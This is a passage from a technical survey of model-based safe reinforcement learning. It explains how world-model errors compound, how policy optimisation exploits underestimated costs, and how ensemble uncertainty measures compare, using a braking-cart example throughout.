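For example, suppose a model predicts a drone's position over 50 steps and introduces a new 1 cm error at each step. If a built-in autopilot removes a tenth of any deviation at each step, $L$ is 0.9 and the total error is at most about 0.1 m. If deviations persist unchanged, $L$ is 1 and the errors add up to 0.5 m. If the dynamics amplify each deviation by a tenth at each step, $L$ is 1.1 and the bound reaches 11.6 m. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that values above 1 are typical in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot touches objects. It proposes predicting the state many steps ahead directly, which avoids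 feeding predictions back into the model, but concedes that the direct prediction may be harder to learn.

The proof also works with the multiplication factor of the real dynamics, as in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026). The one-step error must then be small at the simulated states, which may lie where there are no data. If the proof uses the model's factor, the error must instead be small at the real states, where a developer can record data and check it.

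Both versions assume a fixed sequence of actions. But a policy reacts to the state, so its corrections also affect how deviations grow. A good balancing policy can shrink deviations in a robot that would topple without control. If the policy overcorrects, it can amplify them even in a robot that would otherwise be stable.

How much a position error matters for safety depends on the margin. The cart's predicted stop is 9 cm from the edge, so an error of 10 cm can change a predicted cost of 0 into a real cost of 1. If the predicted stop were 2 m from the edge, the same error would not change the cost.

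### Errors count where the policy goes in the model

The simulation lemma uses the largest error anywhere, including in states that the policy never visits. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a cost lemma that replaces the largest error with an average. In terms of total variation distance, it is

$$J_c(\pi,p)\;\le\;J_c(\pi,\hat p)+\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat\rho}\Big[D_{TV}\big(p(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

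where $\hat\rho$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state and action when it acts in the world model. Suppose the model is exact for 99% of that time and has an error of 0.1 for the remaining 1%. The average error is 0.001, so with $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$ the real cost is at most 9.9 above the predicted one. The simulation lemma would have to use the maximum of 0.1 and would allow an error of 990, when the cost itself cannot exceed 100.

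The proof starts from an exact equation:

$$J_c(\pi,p)-J_c(\pi,\hat p)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{(\hat s_t,a_t)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}V(s')\Big].$$

At each step of a synthetic rollout, the calculation compares the cost that would accumulate in the real environment from the real next state with the cost that would accumulate there from the predicted next state. The sum of these differences is the whole error in the predicted cost.

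As an example, the table shows the synthetic rollout for the cart that brakes too late on the wet floor. The rollout assumes dry-floor friction and uses steps of 0.1 s without discounting.

| Time since braking began (s) | Speed in the model (m/s) | Distance to the edge in the model (m) | Distance needed to stop on the wet floor (m) | True future cost from this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1 |
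| 0.1 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | under 0.01 | 0 |

All five braking steps, including the short final one in which the cart comes to rest, use the wrong friction, but the error in predicted cost comes from the step between 0.2 s and 0.3 s. A real cart starting from the state at 0.2 s would still be moving too fast to stop at 0.3 s, but the model predicts a state from which it could stop even on the wet floor. This replaces a true future cost of 1 with 0. If one approach in ten ends on the wet stretch, this error accounts for the entire gap between the predicted cost of zero and the real expected cost of 0.1. A bound based on total variation distance counts all five steps in full and allows a gap of 0.5.

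The cost lemma also shows why a policy can meet the cost limit in the model and exceed it in reality. A policy is safe only if the predicted cost plus the error term stays below the limit, and ordinary training does not control the error term. Ma and colleagues' method, CAP, adds an estimate of the error term to the predicted cost.

Their experiments without this addition show how large the gap can be. A simulated running robot with a cost limit of 152 on its speed ended training at a real cost of 198.1 and exceeded the limit in 80 of about 100 episodes. Some of that excess may come from the planner, which looked only 30 steps ahead in 1,000-step episodes. A 64-cell grid world gives cleaner evidence because the group could solve the constrained problem exactly for each learned model. The final policies had an average cost of 0.097, just under the limit of 0.1, but on average 10 of the 30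 policies computed during training broke the limit.

### Bounding the cost of a policy update

A developer who already has a safe policy can ask a narrower question: by how much could the next update raise its real cost? Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, derive a bound for a change from the present policy $\pi$ to a new policy $\pi'$:

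$$J_c(\pi',p)\;\le\;J_c(\pi,p)+\frac{A}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\,\delta}{1-\gamma}\Big[\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2+2\,\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\big)\Big].$$

- $A$ is the model's estimate of how much the new policy's actions add to the cost, averaged over the states that the present policy visits in the model.
- $\epsilon_\pi$ is the policy change, the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in any state.
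- $\epsilon_m$ is the model error, the largest total variation distance between real and predicted next states.
- $\delta$ is the largest amount by which one transition can change the model's estimate of the total cost.

The last term of the bound is a penalty for all possible errors in the estimate $A$. With $\gamma=0.99$, its size in multiples of $\delta$ is as follows.

| | No model error | Model error 0.01 | Model error 0.1 |
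|---|---|---|---|
| Policy change 0.01 | 4.0 | 11.9 | 83.6 |
| Policy change 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 8.0 |
| No policy change | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the current policy has a real cost of 5, the limit is 10, $\delta$ is 1, and the model predicts no change in cost. With a model error of 0.01, the bound cannot certify a policy change of 0.01, because it only guarantees that the new cost is at most 5 + 11.9 = 16.9, which is over the limit. It can certify a change of 0.001.

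The bottom row is zero because every term in the penalty has a factor of $\epsilon_\pi$, which is zero when the policy stays the same. The bound starts from $J_c(\pi,p)$, the real cost of the current policy, which the developer can estimate by running that policy. The model has to predict only the change in cost, and if the policy stays the same, its real cost does not change, however wrong the model is.

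This advantage depends on recent measurements of the real cost. In Dyna-style training, a policy often goes through many updates between rounds of real data collection, and $\epsilon_\pi$ then has to cover the total change since the last policy whose real cost the developer measured. A hundred updates of 0.001 each can add up to a change of 0.1. The measured cost is also only an estimate, and it is less reliable if failures are rare.

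Zanger and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the maxima in the bound for a large state space. Their practical algorithm limits average policy change and average ensemble disagreement instead, so its safety is only approximate.

### Worst cases, cancelling errors and an unknown maximum

All these bounds assume the worst case. In the exact equation above, the one-step differences can be positive or negative, so a model that overlooks a hazard in one place and predicts a non-existent one elsewhere may get the total cost about right. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives a similar sum and takes absolute values only afterwards to obtain a bound. Citing Lobel and Parr's result, it concludes that worst-case analysis can't be sharpened much, so better guarantees have to come from training models differently.

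However, model exploitation makes such cancelling unreliable, because a policy trained in the model will avoid the imaginary hazard and may head for the real one that is missing from the model.

In practice, the developer does not know the errors that the formulas need. If a state-action pair never occurs in the data, the prediction for it can be wrong by any amount. A robot with continuous states almost never returns to exactly the same state, so even a pair that does occur usually has a single observed next state rather than a distribution.

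In a small discrete problem, the developer can bound the error from the number of visits to each combination of state and action, but a tight bound requires a lot of data. The formula that Ma and colleagues use would require about 790,000 recorded transitions for each of the 256 combinations in their grid world, or roughly 200 million in total, to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 everywhere with 95% confidence. Their experiment collected 15,000 transitions.

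*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies the worst case only to the region where rollouts use the model, and only to the steps before a rollout leaves that region. For a ten-step rollout with a one-step error of at most 0.01, a cost of at most 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, the predicted cost can be off by at most about 1.0 out of a possible 9.6 under the paper's formula. Choosing the ideal region would still require knowing the true error in each state. Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) recommend using epistemic uncertainty instead, assuming the networks are flexible enough to represent the real dynamics.

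*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes another version of the simulation lemma, with one term for the model's error and another for how far the new policy differs from the policy that collected the data. This version more closely matches what a developer can check, because held-out data can be used to estimate the model's average error in the states the old policy visited. The second term has to account for the states that only the new policy visits.

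### How errors grow in practice

Measured error growth depends on the model and the task, and often differs from the worst case. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of world model, including on simple physical tasks without randomness or hidden state. The error of MoSim, which learns equations of motion, grew exponentially with rollout length, while the errors of the other three models changed much less. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

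Although MoSim's error grew exponentially, it had the lowest average error over 90-step rollouts on three of the four physical tasks for which the paper lists results. On one of them, the rotation of a rigid body, its mean squared error was about 0.0000001, against 0.084 for a recurrent model. On the video game Pong, it had the highest error of the four models. An error curve can be flat because the model was already far off at the start, so the size of the error at the planned rollout length is more informative than the shape of the curve. All four models learned from randomly collected episodes, so the comparison does not measure the effect of a policy that moves away from the data.

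A small one-step error does not guarantee a small error later, either. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced the dynamics model of a system called the Robotic World Model and trained it in two ways. One version learned to predict single steps from real states, and the other learned from its own eight-step rollouts. On episodes that were not in the training data, the single-step version's error after 368 steps was 5.9 times as large as the rollout version's, and the rollout version was more accurate in all ten episodes. In one pair of test episodes, the single-step version did worse at this horizon than predicting the average of the training data. It was more accurate for a single step, however, so a developer who selected models by one-step error would have picked the wrong one for long rollouts.

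A single error figure can also hide which part of the prediction fails. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) makes this objection to the term "compounding error". It distinguishes predicting positions, velocities and accelerations from reproducing the forces and constraints behind them, such as mass, friction and contact. In the cart example, the synthetic rollout looks smooth and plausible, and only its friction is wrong.

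The effect of model errors also depends on how an algorithm uses the predictions. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) replaced the learned models in value expansion methods with an exact simulator, which removed all model error but made little difference to the results. The study excluded Dyna-style methods because they can obviously benefit from a perfect model, so its result doesn't show that model error is harmless for them.

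Shorter rollouts reduce compounding error, but they make the cost estimate depend more on the critic. If a rollout stops after $H$ steps, the critic estimates the cost of all later steps, and its error enters the total with weight $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 steps and less than 1% after 512 steps.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that this can matter more than compounding error. Their algorithm learns from a fixed dataset without penalising uncertain actions. It regularly uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, ending them early where the ensemble disagrees too much. Versions with short rollouts failed because the critic severely overestimated future reward. The experiments measured only reward. In a safety task, the corresponding mistake would be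 for the critic to underestimate future cost. The bounds above would not account for that mistake, because they cover only the world model's errors.

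## How policy training amplifies errors in synthetic data

A world model overestimates the cost of some policies and underestimates the cost of others. These errors would not systematically make a randomly chosen policy look safe. But training searches for policies with high estimated reward and low estimated cost, so it tends to favor policies whose reward the model overestimates or whose cost it underestimates, a problem called model exploitation.

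### Why optimisation finds underestimated costs

Suppose a developer compares 100 policies that all have a true expected cost of 30, against a limit of 25, so none of them is safe. The model's estimate of each cost has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. Each policy has a 16% chance of an error below −5, which would make it look safe. At least one of the 100 almost certainly looks safe, and the lowest of the 100 estimates averages about 17.5.

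| Policies compared | Chance that at least one looks safe | Average of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 30.0 |
| 10 | 82% | 22.3 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 17.5 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 13.8 |

Each policy's estimate is correct on average before the comparison, but picking the lowest estimate tends to select one that is too low. The selected policy's estimate is too low by about 12.5 on average, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Frauenknecht and colleagues formalise model exploitation similarly, as the amount by which a policy's real return may fall short of its return in the model.

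Adding safe policies to the candidates does not necessarily help. Suppose 50 policies have a true cost of 20 and the other 50 a true cost of 30, and the unsafe ones earn more reward because they drive faster. A developer who takes the highest-reward policy that appears to meet the limit will pick an unsafe one more than 99.9% of the time.

Assuming independent errors exaggerates the effect, because similar policies visit similar states and their estimates share the model's errors there. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the lowest of 100 estimates averages about 26, and the chance that at least one policy looks safe drops to about 41%. However, training makes thousands of small updates, each in a direction that improves the policy's estimated performance, rather than drawing 100 policies at random. An estimated cost is the true cost plus an error, so an update can lower the estimate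 by lowering either one.

More synthetic rollouts average out chance variation but leave the model's errors unchanged. If those errors are the only source of error in the estimate, retesting the selected policy in the same model gives 17.5 again. A new estimate with an independent error would average 30 and would exceed the limit 84% of the time. A second model trained on the same data may not provide such an estimate, because it can share the first model's errors.

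In the cart example, the predicted cost is wrong only for braking points between 0.41 m and 1.02 m from the edge, which are the stopping distances on dry and wet floors. A braking point picked at random between 0.41 m and 5 m would fall in that range 13% of the time, but training reliably moves it there.

### Wrong values at imagined states

Model errors also affect training through the critic. For each transition from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$, training moves the critic's cost estimate towards a target:

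$$Q_c(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; c+\gamma_c\,Q_c\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The target is the cost of the current step plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. If the estimate at $s'$ is wrong, the update passes the error on to $s$, and later updates pass it on to the states that lead to $s$. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, missing a cost of 1 at an imagined state makes the estimate ten steps earlier about 0.90 too low.

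Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020), in *Hallucinating Value*, studied the effects of imagined states that do not exist in the real environment, which they call hallucinated states. In one such state, the cart could be rolling at platform height half a metre past the edge. A model that has to learn costs from data without any falls may predict this state by continuing the motion it learned on the platform, and assign it zero cost.

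No real cart is ever in that state, so real data cannot directly correct the critic's estimate for it. The estimate depends on the network's initial weights, which usually produce outputs near zero, and on what the network has learned about nearby states. The recorded states near the edge had no cost, so the estimate is likely to be close to zero.

To test the idea, the group built Borderworld, a grid in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal and can never enter the border cells. In an expanded version of the paper, the grid had 42 × 42 cells, and the model's only error was predicting that the agent could move into the border. Every cell started with a value of 1, so the border looked as good as the goal.

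Three variants of Dyna-style training that updated real states towards the values of simulated ones improved slightly and then stopped learning. High values had spread from the border to the real cells beside it, and the agent headed for the border instead of the goal. Two other variants collected far more reward. They ran the model backwards from observed states, so their targets used only the values of real states.

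Jafferjee and colleagues chose the model's flaw and the initial values to produce this effect, so they also ran experiments on three standard tasks with models learned from 100,000 real transitions. On two of them, Catcher and Puddleworld, the same three variants did worse than Q-learning, a basic algorithm used here without a world model. On the third, balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three beat Q-learning. One of the variants with real targets also did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld, so hallucinated values can't explain every result.

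### Training can fail even with an exact model

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) tested whether wrong predictions are the only problem for offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset and collect no new real data. The experiment replaced the learned world model in MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertain predictions, with the true simulator, so that its predictions would be perfect.

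On nine datasets from simulated walking, hopping and running robots, MOBILE's average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5. All three scores for the walking robot fell by more than 90%, while two of the three for the running robot hardly changed.

An exact model has no uncertainty, so eliminating the model error also reduced the penalty to zero. The penalty had apparently been suppressing a second problem, which the exact model did not remove. The result therefore doesn't mean that accurate predictions are harmful.

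Offline methods usually start short rollouts from recorded states to limit compounding error. Because these rollouts end early, some states can occur only at the last step, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call them "edge-of-reach" states. They appear in the critic's training data as the next state $s'$ but never as the current state $s$, so training uses their values in targets without ever updating those values directly.

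Suppose every recorded state of the cart is at least 1 m from the edge, the cart never exceeds 2 m/s, and a rollout lasts three steps of 0.1 s. After two steps the cart is at least 0.6 m from the edge, and after three steps at least 0.4 m. States between 0.4 m and 0.6 m from the edge can therefore occur only at the end of a rollout. At 2 m/s on the wet floor, the true future cost of these states is 1, but no rollout is long enough to include a fall. The synthetic data are therefore consistent with an estimated future cost of zero, even if the model's friction for the wet floor is exactly right.

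The group confirmed the mechanism in a simple two-dimensional environment with exact dynamics, where rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to move toward states with untrained values, and eventually no longer followed the reward function at all. The policy learned the task when the group supplied correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

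On the benchmark robots, the critic's estimates grew too large to have been produced by model errors. Model errors could have produced them only if the predicted rewards had reached around 100 million per step, but those rewards stayed below 10.

Model error alone therefore cannot explain why these methods fail. A developer who responds to an unsafe policy only by improving the world model may miss the cause, or make the result worse if an uncertainty penalty was hiding that cause. Model error can still matter, however. Sims and colleagues point out that learned models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, so untrained values are the main problem, but that both problems could occur together in other settings.

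RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their reward estimates in each target. With the true simulator, it averaged 96.0 on the same nine datasets. For costs, the equivalent would be to use the highest estimate.

Later work supports the view that the critic can fail even when the model is accurate. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, gave exact one-step predictions to MBPO, a popular Dyna-style algorithm that keeps collecting real data. On four of six simulated control tasks, it still did not consistently learn faster than the same algorithm without synthetic data. Model error also mattered, because the critic underestimated future reward much less severely with the exact model.

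Ni and colleagues extended the analysis by Sims and colleagues and used long rollouts to reduce the critic's overestimates. Across 33 offline datasets, their algorithm performed about as well as leading methods that build in caution, and it set new best results on seven.

According to *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), short rollouts also require many more bootstrapped updates, whose biases accumulate. Information about a fall 100 steps ahead needs 100 successive one-step updates to reach the present state. Ten-step updates reduce this to ten, but each update depends on ten predictions in a row.

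### The failures that are missing from the data

A careful agent rarely fails, so the real data also contain few examples of failure. The model therefore has to extrapolate the costs in unsafe states, which are the costs that matter most. Latyshev and colleagues describe this conflict between accuracy and safety.

Missing data can also cause a cost predictor to generalize incorrectly. Suppose the cart's first policy approaches the edge only at walking pace or slower. Every recorded state near the edge then has a low speed and no cost. A cost predictor can fit these data perfectly by learning that being near the edge is harmless, even though the approaches were harmless only because the cart was slow. It would then predict no cost for a faster policy at the same positions.

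Average prediction accuracy hides errors on hazardous transitions because they are a small share of the data. Suppose 20 of 100,000 transitions end in a failure. A predictor that never predicts failure is right 99.98% of the time. Another that recognises all 20 failures but raises 100 false alarms is right 99.9% of the time. A developer who chooses by accuracy would pick the first, even though it misses every failure.

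Holding out a tenth of the data for testing doesn't solve this, because the test set would contain only about two failures. The developer could calculate the error on failures separately, but two examples are too few for a reliable estimate.

The model's average error also depends on which transitions the policy encounters. Suppose the model's one-step error, measured as total variation distance, is 0.5 for hazardous transitions and 0.001 for all others. If hazardous transitions make up 0.02% of the old policy's data, the average error is 0.0011. If they make up 5% of the new policy's transitions, the average is 0.026, about 24 times as large, although the model has not changed. A test on the old policy's data would still give 0.0011.

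Synthetic data can outweigh the few failures that the developer has recorded. By default, MBPO takes about 95% of each training batch from synthetic rollouts, so a batch of 256 transitions contains about 13 real ones. If 0.02% of the real transitions are failures and sampling is uniform, the critic trains on a real failure about once in 390 batches. If the world model predicts no failures near the edge, then between those real failures the critic trains on a great many synthetic transitions in which the edge is harmless.

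### How misled exploration harms the next model

In Dyna-style training, the policy also determines where the next real data come from. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, describe a vicious cycle in which unreliable rollouts lead the agent to explore places that are either already familiar or implausible. The data it collects there do little to improve the model, so the next policy also trains on unreliable rollouts.

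They use "knowledge boundary" to mean the limit of the region where a model's predictions are reliable. Their method adds five small neural networks to DreamerV3, an established algorithm that trains its policy on rollouts from a learned world model. Each network predicts an encoded version of the next observation, and the variance among the five predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

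- The agent receives a bonus reward for actions on which the networks disagree, so that it collects data near the boundary.
- A filter removes unreliable rollouts before the policy and critic train on them. It marks a state as risky if the disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that step of the rollout, and discards the rollout if at least a quarter of its states are risky.

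The filter compares each step with the same step in other rollouts because uncertainty normally rises along a rollout. In the experiments, this worked better than using one average for all steps. However, the threshold is relative, so if all rollouts are equally unreliable at a given step, the filter keeps them all. It would also keep the cart's rollouts on the wet stretch if the five networks agreed on the wrong friction.

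Liu and colleagues tested the method on motorway driving in the simulator CARLA, with 100,000 training steps and five runs per algorithm. The table compares it with DreamerV3 and HarmonyDream, which learn world models, and with DrQ, which does not.

| | Episode reward | Distance driven (m) | Crash intensity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 154 | 95 | 2,419 |
| DreamerV3 | 375 | 391 | 2,449 |
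| HarmonyDream | 413 | 426 | 3,128 |
| Liu and colleagues | 476 | 502 | 3,064 |

The new method earned 27% more reward than DreamerV3 and drove 28% further, but its crash intensity was 25% higher. If crash intensity is a total per episode, the amount per metre was about the same, at 6.1 for the new method and 6.3 for DreamerV3. Either way, the table does not show that driving became safer. Less braking does not necessarily mean safer driving either, though Liu and colleagues take the method's low average braking as a sign of a more stable and efficient policy.

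The method also improved reward on other tasks. It averaged 608 on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks, against 457 for DreamerV3, and had the best score in four of five Atari games. The group deliberately chose control tasks and games on which DreamerV3 did relatively poorly, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

On the driving task, the bonus and the filter each improved on DreamerV3 when used alone, and the two together did better than either alone. This result is consistent with poor exploration and unreliable rollouts reinforcing each other, but the bonus and the filter could also help independently. A more direct test would measure, over successive rounds, whether a worse model leads to worse data and whether those data make the next model worse.

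In the paper, the new agent visited a wider range of states than DreamerV3 at the same stage of training. In a safety task, wider exploration could also mean more visits to hazards, which the cost limit would have to restrict.

### When real data correct an over-optimistic model

The loop between policy and data can also correct errors. If the model underestimates the cost of an action, the policy tries that action in reality, the developer records the true cost, and the next model can learn from an example the previous one lacked. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil describe how real experience similarly corrects reward estimates that are too high, because the policy seeks out the overestimated states. Estimates that are too low are harder to correct, because the policy avoids the actions that would disprove them.

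The directions are reversed for costs. Overestimated costs tend to persist because the policy avoids places that are actually safe. The policy is then too cautious and loses reward. Underestimated costs are more dangerous, but real data are more likely to correct them.

The correction can be slow or incomplete. Jafferjee and colleagues updated their models every 32 steps during training, but the variants that used simulated states as targets still did worse on Catcher and Puddleworld than the variant that ran the model backwards over several steps. They also note that a model may become more accurate in one region while getting worse in another.

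When a model is wrong about a safety cost, the observation that corrects it may itself be a failure. Once the cart's policy brakes only 0.5 m from the edge, the first approach on the wet stretch ends in a fall. If one approach in ten is on the wet stretch, there is a 12% chance that 20 approaches in a row are all dry. In that case, the developer would have 20 more successful stops, which would give the next model more evidence for the wrong friction. After a fall, the data include only one example of wet braking among thousands of dry ones, and a network may still fit it as noise.

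Developers can sometimes discover a model error before it causes a failure, though. If the policy had first moved its braking point to 1.2 m, a stop on the wet stretch would have ended 18 cm from the edge instead of the predicted 79 cm, and the developer would have seen the error without losing the cart. With 20 real approaches at that stage, the chance of at least one on the wet stretch would have been 88%.

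Whether the cart falls before real data corrects the model therefore depends partly on how much the policy changes between rounds of data collection. If training shifts the braking point from 2 m to 0.5 m in one round, the cart never makes the intermediate stops that would have revealed the low friction. Gradual changes help only if the error produces a measurable warning before the first fall, in this case the longer stopping distance. A hole in the floor that the cart's sensors cannot detect would give no such warning.

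## Measuring what the world model does not know

The cart's developer wants to know, before the cart reaches the wet stretch, that the model has no data there. This requires an uncertainty measure, calculated for every state and action, that rises where the model lacks data. The developer can use it to rank predictions and discard the least reliable ones, or to estimate the likely size of an error, say 10 cm, and give the policy a matching safety margin. These uses need separate tests because a measure can rank errors well and still badly misjudge their size.

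### Training networks that differ

Disagreement within an ensemble is informative only if training could have produced different networks. The easiest ways to vary the networks are to give each one random initial weights and its own shuffled order of training batches, and Zanger and colleagues do both. Frauenknecht and colleagues also train each network on its own random resample of the data. If a developer draws as many transitions as were recorded, with replacement, each resample misses about 37% of them. A transition that occurs only once is then missing for roughly a third of the networks, so the networks tend to differ most where data are sparse. Eisele and colleagues use each small batch of transitions to update a single, randomly chosen network. None of these methods can add missing data, so every resample of the cart's data still contains only dry stops.

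Networks that share layers have fewer parameters that can differ. RWM-U, the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, has one shared recurrent network with five small output networks on top. According to *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Five separately trained networks roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

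Some measures also use the variance that each network predicts, but training can make this variance inaccurate. Zanger and colleagues note that predicted variances can be erratic outside the training data, and they train each variance to match the squared error of the mean prediction. RWM-U's code instead minimises the squared error of a random sample from the predicted distribution, a loss that is lowest when the variance is zero. In the released model, the actual one-step error was 1,827 times the predicted standard deviation. RWM-U does not use these variances when it penalises uncertain actions, but a measure that divides by them would be useless.

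### Four formulas

Let network $e$ predict a normal distribution $\mathcal N_e$ with mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the $E$ means. The simplest measure is the variance of the means, the epistemic part of the total variance. For several state variables, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as

$$u_{\text{var}}=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\|\mu_e-\bar\mu\|^2 .$$

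MOPO, an offline method from 2020, instead uses the largest predicted standard deviation, $u_{\max}=\max_e\|\sigma_e\|$. This estimates noise and does not compare the means.

Zanger and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. For one state variable it is

$$D_{KL}(\mathcal N_e\,\|\,\mathcal N_f)=\ln\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_e}+\frac{\sigma_e^2+(\mu_e-\mu_f)^2}{2\sigma_f^2}-\frac12 ,$$

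and their measure is the average over all ordered pairs of networks:

$$u_{KL}=\frac{1}{E(E-1)}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{f\neq e}D_{KL}(\mathcal N_e\,\|\,\mathcal N_f).$$

An older measure compares each network with the mixture of all of them. It has no closed formula, which makes it slow when every simulated step needs an uncertainty estimate. MACURA, the algorithm that Frauenknecht and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead compares each pair of networks with a compromise distribution $\mathcal N_{ef}$ between them:

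$$u_{GJS}=\frac{2}{E(E-1)}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{f<e}\tfrac12\Big[D_{KL}(\mathcal N_e\,\|\,\mathcal N_{ef})+D_{KL}(\mathcal N_f\,\|\,\mathcal N_{ef})\Big],$$

$$\sigma_{ef}^2=\Big(\frac{1}{2\sigma_e^2}+\frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mu_{ef}=\sigma_{ef}^2\Big(\frac{\mu_e}{2\sigma_e^2}+\frac{\mu_f}{2\sigma_f^2}\Big).$$

GJS stands for geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence. The compromise mean lies closer to the network that predicts less noise.

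The table applies the four measures to the drone near a wall. In Case A, the air is gusty and the networks make nearly the same predictions. In Case B, there is a steady current that has never been measured, and the networks' predictions differ.

| | Case A | Case B | Effect of switching from metres to centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the means | 0.004 m² | 0.244 m² | 10,000 times larger |
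| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 100 times larger |
| Average pairwise KL divergence | 0.02 | 30.5 | none |
| MACURA's measure | 0.005 | 7.6 | none |

The largest predicted standard deviation ranks the gusts above the unmeasured current, which is the wrong order for this purpose. A threshold of 0.3 m would keep the drone out of the gusts but let it fly into the current.

The variance of the means excludes predicted noise, but it depends on units. If the state includes a position in metres and a speed in metres per second, the choice of units affects how much each contributes to the variance, so developers have to rescale the variables first.

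The two divergences divide by the predicted noise, so they don't depend on units, but noise still affects them. A 10 cm difference between two means counts 25 times as much when both networks predict a standard deviation of 0.1 m as when both predict 0.5 m. The divergences also increase when the networks disagree about the noise itself. Two networks that both predict a drift of 1 m, but with standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.2 m, have an average KL divergence of 0.56.

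The better measure depends on the use. Total variation distance, the error measure in the simulation lemma, is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, so a divergence is the natural choice for bounding a predicted cost. However, the bound requires the divergence between the model and the real environment, for which Zanger and colleagues substitute the divergence between networks. For a safety margin in metres, the variance of the means is easier to interpret.

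### Measured correlations with real errors

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several uncertainty measures with the true prediction error on simulated robots. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure ranks all predictions correctly by error and about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to error. One test used transitions from datasets that other policies had collected. The other used rollouts of policies that had exploited the model, and the group replayed each predicted step in the simulator.

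| | Running robot, other policies' data | Running robot, exploiting policies | Hopping robot, other policies' data | Hopping robot, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| KL divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

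The largest predicted standard deviation does almost as well as the measures that compare means. These simulators have no noise, so the variance the networks learn can only reflect their own errors. In gusty air, the variance would also reflect the gusts, and the measure would probably do much worse.

The divergence did badly on both robots. Lu and colleagues suspect that such measures are sensitive to poorly estimated variances, and note that this one was designed for much smaller datasets. The comparison did not include the average pairwise KL divergence or MACURA's measure, but anyone who uses either should check the predicted variances first.

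The correlation for the running robot fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 on the policies that exploited the model, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch.

Newer results also show that ensemble disagreement ranks errors well near the training data. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* tested RWM-U's released model on ten recorded episodes of a simulated four-legged robot. Disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of the five ensemble members' mean predictions, had a rank correlation with the real error of 0.83 for one step and 0.90 over 100 steps. Errors and disagreement both tend to grow along a rollout, so a step counter would also correlate with the error, but disagreement did better than the counter from eight steps on. Nobody recorded which data trained the released model, so the ten episodes may include some of its training data. Disagreement also ranked errors better than the counter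 in models trained for the paper and tested on held-out episodes.

The disagreement was far too small as an estimate of the error. If the estimate were right and errors were normally distributed, 68% of them would be within one standard deviation. Only 16% were within that range at one step, and 4.6% over 100 steps.

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) experimented with DreamerV3 and found that disagreement ranked errors well only near the training data. A score that combined disagreement with a correction for distance from the data ranked errors worse than disagreement alone when Vakalis transferred it to new conditions.

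### Gaussian processes, Bayesian networks and single-model signals

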